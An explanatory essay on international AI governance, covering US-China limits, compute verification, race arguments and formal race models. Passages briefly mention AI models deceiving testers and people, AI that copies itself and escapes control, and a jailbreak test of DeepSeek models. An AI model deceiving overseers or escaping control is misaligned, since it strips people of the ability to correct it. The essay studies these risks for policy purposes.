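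The form of the limit may matter as much as the threat. If the United States and China agreed to halve the speed of their AI development, China would stay behind. If they agreed not to build models above a certain level of ability, China could catch up to that level. China would probably prefer the cap, and American officials who want to keep their country's lead would dislike it for the same reason.

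In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei welcomed the incident channel, repeated his support for export controls and said that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes broad preemption. Amodei therefore wants international oversight while letting the states keep theirs.

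### A worldwide body

Countries that do not build frontier models have no part in talks between the United States and China, although an AI catastrophe could kill their citizens too. They can take part in discussions at the United Nations, where the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, along with a regular dialogue among governments on how to govern it.

The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Like the UN's climate panel, it summarizes the evidence without telling governments what to do. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The resolution that created the dialogue scheduled meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

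Neither body can inspect a laboratory or fine a company. They could still make an agreement easier by helping governments settle what the dangers are. An American official may not believe a Chinese claim that models can deceive their testers, but might believe it from a panel that included scientists from both countries and many others.

A treaty could go much further. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed the letter when AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The letter did not say how the ban would work.

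Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published a detailed draft agreement the following month. It would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Developers would need approval and monitoring even for training runs well below that limit, and owners of even small clusters of advanced AI chips would have to move them to sites that inspectors could monitor. By most outside estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times the limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, so the agreement would prevent developers from training even another model on that scale.

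Such a treaty would need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Korea Times article proposes starting with companies' voluntary promises and independent evaluation, then moving to binding rules and an international enforcement body.

### Could anyone check that rivals comply?

Critics of these proposals can point to the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The treaty had no inspections. AI research could be easier to hide, because satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but not whether a data center is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. If a superior model would bring a decisive military advantage, a country that kept its promise while its rival cheated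 could be worse off than if it had never signed. Inspections would also be risky, because they would bring foreign officials close to each country's most valuable secrets.

Most replies rely on frontier training's need for an enormous number of chips. A modern AI chip might perform about 400 trillion useful operations per second during training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days and draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest features on them.

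*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) separates checks a government can make without a rival's permission from those that need both sides' cooperation. A government can track chip sales, watch power plants by satellite and recruit spies, but it must be allowed inside a data center to learn what the chips are doing.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to do that in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check whether the record was genuine and matched the snapshots.

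Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden run used one in every hundred registered chips, a random check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those used. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that tools like these could let rivals slow down without naively trusting each other, as inspections did in nuclear agreements.

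The calculation is encouraging only if inspectors know about all the chips. A country that had secretly stockpiled some, or learned to make its own, could train on those. Lower limits are also harder to enforce, because a run of 10^24 operations would need only about 290 chips for 100 days, few enough to fit in an ordinary office building. The strictest treaties would therefore depend most on finding small, hidden clusters.

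A speed limit on automated research might be even harder to check. A company could comply with any limit on single training runs while thousands of AI agents ran small experiments that improved the next model. Amodei thinks compliance with a full global pause would be extremely difficult to verify, which is why he would start with narrower agreements.

Verification only has to detect a serious violation in time for the other side to respond, the standard American officials used when they defended their missile treaty with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. If a secret training run took six months and inspectors usually found such runs within two, the country that kept the agreement could resume its own work before it fell far behind. Governments do not yet have the tools to promise detection that fast, and developing them is most of what the *Pacing the Frontier* signatories asked for.

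### Slow treaties and lost sovereignty

Even a treaty that inspectors could verify might come too late. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has still not taken effect, partly because the United States and China signed but never ratified it. In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Developers now release new models every few months, so a limit that made sense when negotiations began could be obsolete by the time the Senate voted.

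Some agreements have moved much faster. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that cause it. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying the change at home. An AI treaty could let its members adjust a computing threshold in the same way. But a legislature that ratified such a treaty would give up control over later changes to the threshold, which strengthens the objection about sovereignty.

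Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made that objection at the UN Security Council in September 2025, saying that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump repeated the point in November 2026, when he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Americans could not vote out the officials of a world AI agency, and some of those officials would represent governments that jail their critics. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) warns that such governments, which the US Constitution does not restrain, could use an AI agreement to restrict models' output. A worldwide regulator's mistakes would also be harder to escape. Companies and voters can compare a bad Colorado law with Utah's, but they would have no alternative to compare with a bad global rule.

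The fear about speech is a good reason to keep a treaty narrow, but not to refuse one that limits only dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons. The Supreme Court also said in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot give the US government powers that the Constitution forbids, so the First Amendment would still protect Americans from their own government.

American AI companies are subject to foreign regulation even without a treaty. The European Commission can already fine OpenAI or Anthropic under rules that no American voted for, whereas the American government would at least have a say in negotiating a treaty.

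The administration's conduct suggests that it objects mainly to a central authority. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. A year later he agreed to the incident channel with China.

A treaty could also shift power from the states to the federal government. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law on hunting migratory birds because it carried out a treaty with Britain. If the United States joined a treaty that required one safety audit a year, Congress could use the treaty to justify overriding a state law that required two. Negotiators could prevent this by stating in the treaty that it sets a minimum and leaves stricter domestic rules in place.

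## The case that national leadership comes first

Many of the officials who object to a world AI regulator also object to strict state laws, because either could slow American developers while their Chinese rivals carried on. They think the worst outcome would be for an authoritarian government to have the best AI, so they see a rule that slows the leading country as dangerous in itself.

Politicians mostly make this argument in speeches, where its steps run together. Written out, it has seven premises, though nobody needs all of them.

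1. The country with the best AI will have more military and economic power than its rivals, perhaps decisively more.
2. That country will also set the standards that others follow.
3. People everywhere would be worse off if the leader were an authoritarian government.
4. America is ahead, but by so little that China could overtake it.
5. Safety measures slow down the country that takes them, and its rivals will not slow down too.
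6. Losing the lead would be worse than the harm that safety rules would prevent.
7. Chip controls and better security can widen the lead by more than safety work would use up.

Some people conclude from the first six that the leader should have as few rules as possible. Others replace the sixth with the seventh and conclude that the country should widen its lead, then use part of that lead to work on safety.

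| Premise | Leadership requires fewer rules | A lead buys time for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI brings power | Needed | Needed |
| 2. The leader sets standards | Helpful | Helpful |
| 3. An authoritarian leader would be worse | Needed | Needed |
| 4. The lead is small | Needed | Needed |
| 5. Caution costs time | Needed | Needed |
| 6. Losing is worse than what rules prevent | Needed | Not needed |
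| 7. The lead can grow faster than safety work spends it | Not needed | Needed |

Both versions accept that caution takes time, but they disagree about whether America has time to spare. Suppose a law would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent, but raise the chance that China takes the lead from 10 percent to 12 percent. The law is worth having unless a Chinese lead would be at least half as bad as the catastrophe. The official documents that call for fewer rules contain no such comparison.

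### How much power would a lead bring?

The most modest view of AI's impact is that it is like electricity or the computer, and a country that uses it well grows richer and better armed. If AI does no more than that, a six-month delay would do little lasting damage.

The view at the other end is what Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. It holds that AI systems will eventually do most AI research themselves, so progress will speed up sharply for whoever builds them first. The leader could then use its AI to design weapons and cyberattacks that disable a rival's forces, possibly including its nuclear deterrent.

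On this view, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. Suppose automation makes research five times as fast, and the leader reaches that point six months before its rival. By the time the rival gets there, the leader will have made 30 months of progress at the old pace. The gap would keep growing if better AI kept making research faster, but it could vanish if the rival stole the leader's best model.

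The doctrine also assumes that whoever builds such a system can control it. If they can't, winning the race gains them nothing. Those who want fewer rules mostly treat control as a problem companies will solve as they build the technology, while those who want to use a lead to work on safety think the extra time should go toward solving it.

### Fewer rules

Trump adopted the first version three days after his inauguration, when he signed Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" but does not name China or any other rival. Trump had already revoked President Biden's main order on AI, which required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The new order required officials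 to identify agency actions taken under Biden's order that stood in the way of dominance, and to suspend, revise or rescind them. It also required an action plan within 180 days.

Vice President JD Vance made this case at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He told the other governments that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned them against tightening rules on American technology companies and buying from authoritarian regimes that would "seize your information infrastructure". Deseret News (2025) reported that he then refused to sign the summit's final statement.

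Vance had another argument, which did not depend on competition with China. He thought that large companies ask for safety rules because they can afford to follow them and smaller competitors can't. There is some support for this in the effects of Europe's privacy law. Economists led by Rebecca Janssen found that the law drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. But those apps came mostly from small developers, whom the American frontier laws largely exempt. Vance also said that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

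In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who would soon lead the push for a moratorium on state AI laws, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The hearing would examine how removing regulatory barriers could "secure U.S. dominance", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). Fox Business' *Top AI CEOs to testify at Senate hearing convened by Cruz* (2025) reported that Cruz said beforehand that America should beat China by innovating faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In his opening statement he complained that Biden's order had inspired state legislators to propose audits and risk assessments, according to IAPP.

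The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the data center company CoreWeave. All four urged a hands-off approach, which was a marked change for some of them (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*). Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two years earlier, but now he said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. When Cruz asked whether America was still ahead of China, Altman said it was, but that China was not far behind (Fox Business, *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*).

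### OpenAI's version

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI had already made the fullest case for connecting the race to state law. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030 and that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that such laws would help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than Chinese companies.

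That is true of some laws. California can fine a company in San Francisco but would struggle to collect from a Chinese laboratory that released a free model online. But most bills never pass, and Lehane's example of a state rule on frontier model security was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous September.

OpenAI also cited competition with China to argue that American companies should be free to train models on copyrighted work, since Chinese developers would do so anyway, and that the government should use more AI and help build data centers. Each of these policies would benefit OpenAI even if it had no foreign rivals. The argument could still be right, but evidence about China should count for more than OpenAI's word.

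### The Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It argues that companies therefore need freedom from red tape, "whether at the state or Federal level". The plan tells agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, but it also promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. CNAS, a national security think tank in Washington, published its researchers' comments on the plan, also under the title *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). In them, Vivek Chilukuri describes the funding instruction as a way to achieve something like the moratorium that the Senate had just rejected.

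But the plan is less hostile to safety work than its opening suggests. It calls for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for weapons and cyber risks. It argues, sensibly, that because American models are the most capable, testing them shows which dangerous capabilities adversaries will soon have. The leading country gets this early warning only if someone does the testing, which the plan left to voluntary agreements.

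The plan compares AI to the space race, and that history fits the more cautious version of the argument. In January 1967, a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a ground test. NASA flew no crew for the next 20 months while it redesigned the capsule, and it still reached the Moon first.

### A lead as time to be careful

Amodei has argued for years that democracies need a lead partly so that they have room to slow down. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage by scaling up quickly and denying rivals advanced chips. The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up competing with it.

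Amodei connected the lead to safety more directly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, which might let researchers check whether it is deceiving them. He thought well-enforced chip controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to make these methods work before building truly powerful AI. He repeated the idea in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

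Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted much tighter security at American laboratories, and thought that with a healthy lead, the country could give up some of that lead to get safety right. Under his plan, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, the United States would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. It would share the benefits and promise not to interfere if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

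If America led China by six months but needed nine months of extra safety work before it could trust its next model, stopping to do that work would put it three months behind. If chip controls also slowed China by a year, America could do the work and still be nine months ahead. Whether chip controls can slow China that much is an empirical question.

But a country doesn't automatically use its lead for safety. If America were 18 months ahead of China and OpenAI were one month ahead of Google, OpenAI could not pause for nine months without losing its place to Google. Only a rule or agreement binding every American developer would let the country use the time. So this version is an argument for national safety duties. Amodei's September 2026 call for common limits in democratic countries suggests he accepts this.

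Security rules are an even clearer case, because guarding a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, slows researchers down but also protects the lead. A spy who copied the weights could wipe out a year's lead in an afternoon.

### Why the argument favors national governments

Both versions of the case give the national government the central role, because it controls exports and catches spies. The first version also treats the states as obstacles to winning, as Trump did in his December 2025 order.

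This argument is weak as a case for national oversight because a federal safety law would also slow American developers and would be nearly as hard to enforce in China as a state law. Lehane's point about enforcement therefore counts against any domestic rule, state or federal. It supports light regulation, and supports national control only as a means of getting it. Someone who wants to use a lead to make time for safety work needs federal chip controls but has no obvious reason to stop California from collecting safety plans, and Amodei opposes broad preemption.

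Those who put national leadership first see international bodies mainly as constraints on the leader. In the Action Plan, the White House complains that the United Nations, the G7 and others have promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition. It wants American diplomats to use these bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence, and doesn't propose leaving them. A companion order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), calls for other countries to adopt American technology, standards and "governance models".

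This fits awkwardly with having few rules at home, since a country needs a governance model before it can export one. The leader in technology also need not be the one that sets the rules. Dozens of countries have copied the European Union's privacy law, although most of the companies it was aimed at are American. Chilukuri adds that allies who already worry about depending on American cloud companies may be slower to buy American AI if Washington keeps telling them that its goal is dominance.

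### The evidence about China

Supporters most often cite the AI development plan that China's State Council published in 2017. It set targets for 2020 and 2025, and a goal for China to be the world's *zhuyao* center of AI innovation by 2030. English versions often translate *zhuyao* as "primary", but it can also mean "major". The plan shows that China has large ambitions and a timetable, but it is weaker evidence for Lehane's claim that the party is determined to overtake America by 2030.

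China's military ambitions for AI are also on record. The government wrote in its 2019 defense white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army described adapting Meta's free Llama model for military intelligence work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about thirty organizations.

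These two cases are good evidence that China's government would use powerful AI aggressively, but both involved American models, so a wider American lead would not have prevented either. Better safeguards might have stopped the hackers, and tighter control over who could download the model might have stopped the army's researchers. The cases therefore support the version of the argument that puts security and safety first much better than the version that wants fewer rules.

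Some evidence supports the claim that everyone would be worse off if an authoritarian country led in AI. Police in Xinjiang have used software that combines data from cameras, phones and checkpoints to choose whom to investigate, and they sent some of those people to detention camps. In September 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. If models with such weak safeguards led the world, criminals everywhere would have better tools.

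### The charge of exaggeration

Critics say that talk of a race exaggerates China's intentions and what winning would bring. One reply is that Chinese companies, like American ones, have announced the goal of building artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human work. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made this the company's primary objective. A company's goal is not a government's, but the Chinese government could quickly take up a successful project.

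Another reply is to concede some of the exaggeration. When DeepSeek's R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025, Amodei wrote that the company's progress was roughly what one would expect from falling costs. He still wanted chip controls, because he thought the next few years of development would take millions of chips. Lehane wrote that R1 was at best on par with several American models, and treated it as a measure of how close the competition was.

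Aschenbrenner answers that his argument does not require China to be racing already. He expected its government to mobilize once it understood what was at stake, and by then it would be too late for America to start preparing. This is a fair reason to tighten security now, since that would do fairly little harm if he is wrong. It is a much weaker reason to do without safety rules, because a mistake there could also be catastrophic.

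### What officials were saying by late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, American officials talked about AI's dangers far more readily than they had in Paris, where they told a summit that safety was not the subject. Examples of the change include the dialogue with China and Bessent's hopes for shared testing practices.

In August 2026 the White House still described America as "in a race to achieve global dominance" on its *America's AI Action Plan* web page. The administration's actions had changed more than its language, since its export order against Fable 5 that June had held back one of America's own best models.

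## The case against treating AI as a race between nations

Critics of the idea that nations are racing to build AI object to different parts of it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the race to general AI runs mainly between American companies. Others worry that talk of a race between nations could start one. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that even if the race is real, a country would make itself less safe by cutting rules to win it.

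### Who is racing?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing America to superintelligence and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance. He concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

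He accepts that countries compete over AI in other ways. His slides for a 2019 talk, *AGI*, list competition over researchers, business uses, emerging markets and military applications. A country can fall behind in most of these and catch up later. But the first country to build superintelligence might stay ahead permanently, so the prospect of China building it first is a much stronger argument against safety rules than the prospect of China selling more software.

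Ó hÉigeartaigh's main evidence is what China's government does. His *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Abiri reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh calls those rules "quite heavy-handed" and says they held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. A government racing toward superintelligence would be unlikely to delay one of its leading developers in this way.

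The delay is weaker evidence than it seems, though. The rules cover services for the public, so Baidu could keep training better models while it waited, and much of their purpose is to protect the Communist Party's control over speech. Beijing also softened the rules before they took effect by dropping a general licensing requirement, and companies had registered 346 services by March 2025.

Some later evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for how widely people and companies use AI, not for reaching superintelligence. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek let anyone download their models, which would be odd if China thought it was building a decisive weapon. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

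Other evidence counts against him. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, though he also warned of unprecedented risks. That September, Alibaba's chief executive laid out a path to superintelligence. The historian Niall Ferguson sees two races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers, and thinks nobody meaningfully regulates either (Ferguson, 2026).

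The public record therefore supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's claims about China's government more strongly than those about its companies. It cannot rule out a secret program, and Beijing could still change its mind.

His argument about America is stronger. He writes in an op-ed in The Wire China that the race "is being run between U.S. companies", and those companies use the fear of Chinese AI to lobby against oversight. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a study he co-wrote, finds the same message in newspaper ads, industry papers and congressional hearings. The message predates the current technology. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

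The race metaphor may also mislead. Legal scholars writing in Lawfare argue that a race implies a finish line, which AI competition lacks, and that rivals quickly copy whatever the leader learns. People who expect AI to improve itself would reply that the finish line is the point where nobody can catch the leader. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he denies that China's government is acting on that idea.

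### How talk of a race could start one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) separates the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. A race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, make war more likely, and give the winner far too much power. The language could do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it makes careful discussion of safety look like weakness and may convince a rival that it has to race too. Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) cites their paper and adds that race talk makes cooperation between research groups less likely.

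Scholars of international relations call the underlying problem a security dilemma. One country's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which prepares in turn, and both end up less safe. Suppose the United States started a crash program to build superintelligence because it feared that China would. China could not be sure that the program was defensive, so it might start its own, which American officials would then cite as proof that they had been right. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended something close to the first step, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire general AI.

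The Cold War offers a precedent. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had learned that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still went on to build about a thousand, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more. The American buildup must have been one reason the Soviets built theirs, though they had others.

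The danger Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described is real, but so far there is better evidence that race talk affects American policy than Chinese policy. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' progress, but that complaint fits American chip controls at least as well as American speeches. China also set its goal for 2030 in 2017, before competition with China dominated American debates about AI.

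### What a race would put at risk

Rendall and colleagues think that an American attempt to win a race to superintelligence would create three risks.

The most obvious objection to a race is that America could lose it. If China isn't yet trying to get there first, an American sprint might provoke it to start, and China might then win.

A race also raises the risk of war. Armies would hand more decisions to AI and have less time to think in a crisis. A country losing ground might even automate the launch of its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand that came close to doing so. AI power is also hard to measure, unlike numbers of planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war.

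A government might also attack because it expected to be much weaker later. If Chinese officials thought an American laboratory was months from building a system that could disable their nuclear forces, they might strike its data centers or seize the chip factories in Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that zero-sum thinking about AI could lead to a conflict over Taiwan.

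The paper discusses several good reasons to doubt that governments would go that far. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A nuclear power is unlikely to bomb another over computers that seem harmless. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, so the possibility is worth taking seriously.

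The remaining risk is that people lose control of the AI, a danger with no counterpart in earlier arms races. Developers cannot yet reliably give a model the goals they intend. A race would leave less time to solve that problem and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work on it together. It would also reward whoever worried least about losing control. The paper quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative were losing to a rival.

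But rivals share an interest in keeping AI under human control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share methods for controlling AI in the same way, and America could begin without waiting for a treaty. However, a method for making a model follow instructions can also make it more useful, so sharing some safety research would help a rival compete.

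### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use a simple mathematical model to show how competition leads developers to neglect safety. Several teams compete to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, because being careful slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If it isn't, everybody suffers a disaster.

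A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a skill of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both know this, enmity is 1, and A wins ties. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.3. B could then choose a safety level of 0.1, score 0.4 and win. B would accept the resulting 90 percent chance of disaster because losing is worth nothing to it. To be sure of winning, A has to cut its safety level to 0.3. This gives A a score of 0.5, which equals B's highest possible score, reached with no safety. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

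Lower enmity makes both teams safer. If A's safety level is *s* and its lead in skill is *d*, B can win only with a safety level below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to B. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The highest safety level A can choose without giving B a reason to overtake it is therefore *d*/*e*.

| Case | Most safety A can afford | Chance of disaster |
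|---|---|---|
| A leads B by 0.3, enmity 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Same lead, enmity 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Same lead, enmity 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| A third team joins with a skill of 0.7, enmity 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

The extra team raises the chance of disaster because it shrinks A's lead over its closest rival. More teams usually mean a closer race. When skills are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and known to everyone, and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

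More surprisingly, information can also be dangerous. If neither of two such teams knew its own skill or the other's, each would choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50 percent instead of 67 percent. Knowing that a rival is right behind pushes a team to take less care.

These results support Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's worry about rhetoric, since teaching two countries to fear each other's victory raises enmity. They also support Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who want a wide American lead to allow time for safety work. In the model, A can be twice as careful if its lead doubles.

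But the model leaves out most of what governments could do. Teams cannot sign an agreement, and no regulator can set a minimum level of safety. If a regulator could hold both teams to a level of 0.9, A would still win on skill and the chance of disaster would fall to 10 percent. Teams also cannot steal each other's work or share safety research, and each knows exactly how dangerous its choices are. Real developers may underestimate the danger, which would make the race riskier than it is in the model. Each team also acts as a single unit, so the model cannot represent a country whose own companies are racing one another.

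A later model shows that safety rules do not help in every race. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues have developers compete over many rounds and copy whichever strategy is doing best. Developers that skip precautions move faster but may suffer a setback or get caught. When the prize can be won soon, these developers tend to win, which sometimes leaves society worse off. When the prize is far off, society would sometimes gain if developers took more risks, and strict rules would do harm in those cases. The worst outcome in this model is that developers lose their gains. That fits a failed product much better than an engineered pandemic, so the result is a poor argument against rules on catastrophic risk.

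### If the race is real

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, doesn't try to show that the race is imaginary. He calls the policy of cutting safety rules to win it the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

- A burst of speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers down enough to matter.
- Reaching the frontier first, with few rules, makes the country safer overall.

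He disputes the first by citing the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models, and the second by citing regulated industries that kept innovating. His argument against the third covers three periods, which he borrows from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony.

In the near term, the main dangers are cyberattacks and cheap disinformation. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly sent stock prices down. The usual remedies are labels that record where an image came from, rules requiring platforms to disclose how they promote content, and legal liability for foreseeable harm. Companies have little reason to adopt these on their own, so a government that refuses to regulate helps the people who spread disinformation.

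This is the weakest part of his argument. Most of these rules would apply to social media companies and image generators, and Congress could adopt all of them without regulating frontier developers. A foreign intelligence agency can also use a generator that adds no label.

Of the risks over the next one to three years, Abiri worries most about biological weapons. Making one has always required rare skills, and AI could supply some of them. Defenses include testing models before release, checking orders for synthetic DNA and controlling who can download the most dangerous models. A developer that earns more by releasing early has a reason to skimp on testing, and it cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it.

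His point about short leads strengthens the argument here. If rivals can copy an ability within months, a country that rushes to develop a dangerous one also helps its enemies get it sooner.

American rules that delay dangerous help from AI are worth having even if, as an opponent could object, fast copying means a foreign model will soon offer the same help. Suppose an American model could help someone make a pathogen in January, and a Chinese model that anyone could download would offer the same help in July. If the American developer had to add effective safeguards, terrorists would have to wait six months longer, and governments could use that time to prepare vaccines and check DNA orders. If the safeguards held the American model back until September, China would lead for two months. Whether the safeguards would still be worthwhile depends on what a country can do with a two-month lead.

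Abiri argues that in the long term, a country could race to build general AI and then be unable to control it. Unlike a faulty car, an AI that has copied itself and can outthink its makers may be impossible to recall. He therefore wants checks in place before anyone deploys such a system. He also answers three arguments for going faster.

The first argument for racing is that democracies must develop advanced AI first so that it reflects their values. Abiri replies that authoritarian governments could steal or copy the winner's model and remove its safeguards. His evidence is shaky. He says that Meta's Llama 3 leaked within days, but Meta released that model openly, and the one that leaked was the first LLaMA, in 2023. His conclusion is still sound, but it supports strict security at the leading laboratories more directly than it supports other safety rules.

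Another argument is that researchers can only learn to make advanced AI safe by working with it, so rules that delay new models also delay safety research. Abiri answers that developers have full access to today's models and still cannot stop them from deceiving people. He also cites the biologists who paused some genetic experiments in the 1970s, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, and then resumed their work without causing any known public health disaster. Their example shows that a field can survive a pause, but they were not competing over a technology that might decide which country dominated the world.

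The last argument is that a leader's advantages grow while its safety discoveries spread to everyone, so a careful country gives up its position and gets little in return. Abiri says history shows otherwise, and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allowed research on defenses while stigmatizing attacks. The comparison is weak because modern armies had found chemical weapons of limited use and gave up little by banning them, whereas governments expect far more from AI.

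The best reply to Abiri is that even a short lead could be enough. He expects the next lead to shrink because past ones did. But if AI starts doing most AI research, a lead of a few months might become permanent, as Ó hÉigeartaigh himself allows. Aschenbrenner proposes that America win such a lead and use part of it for safety work.

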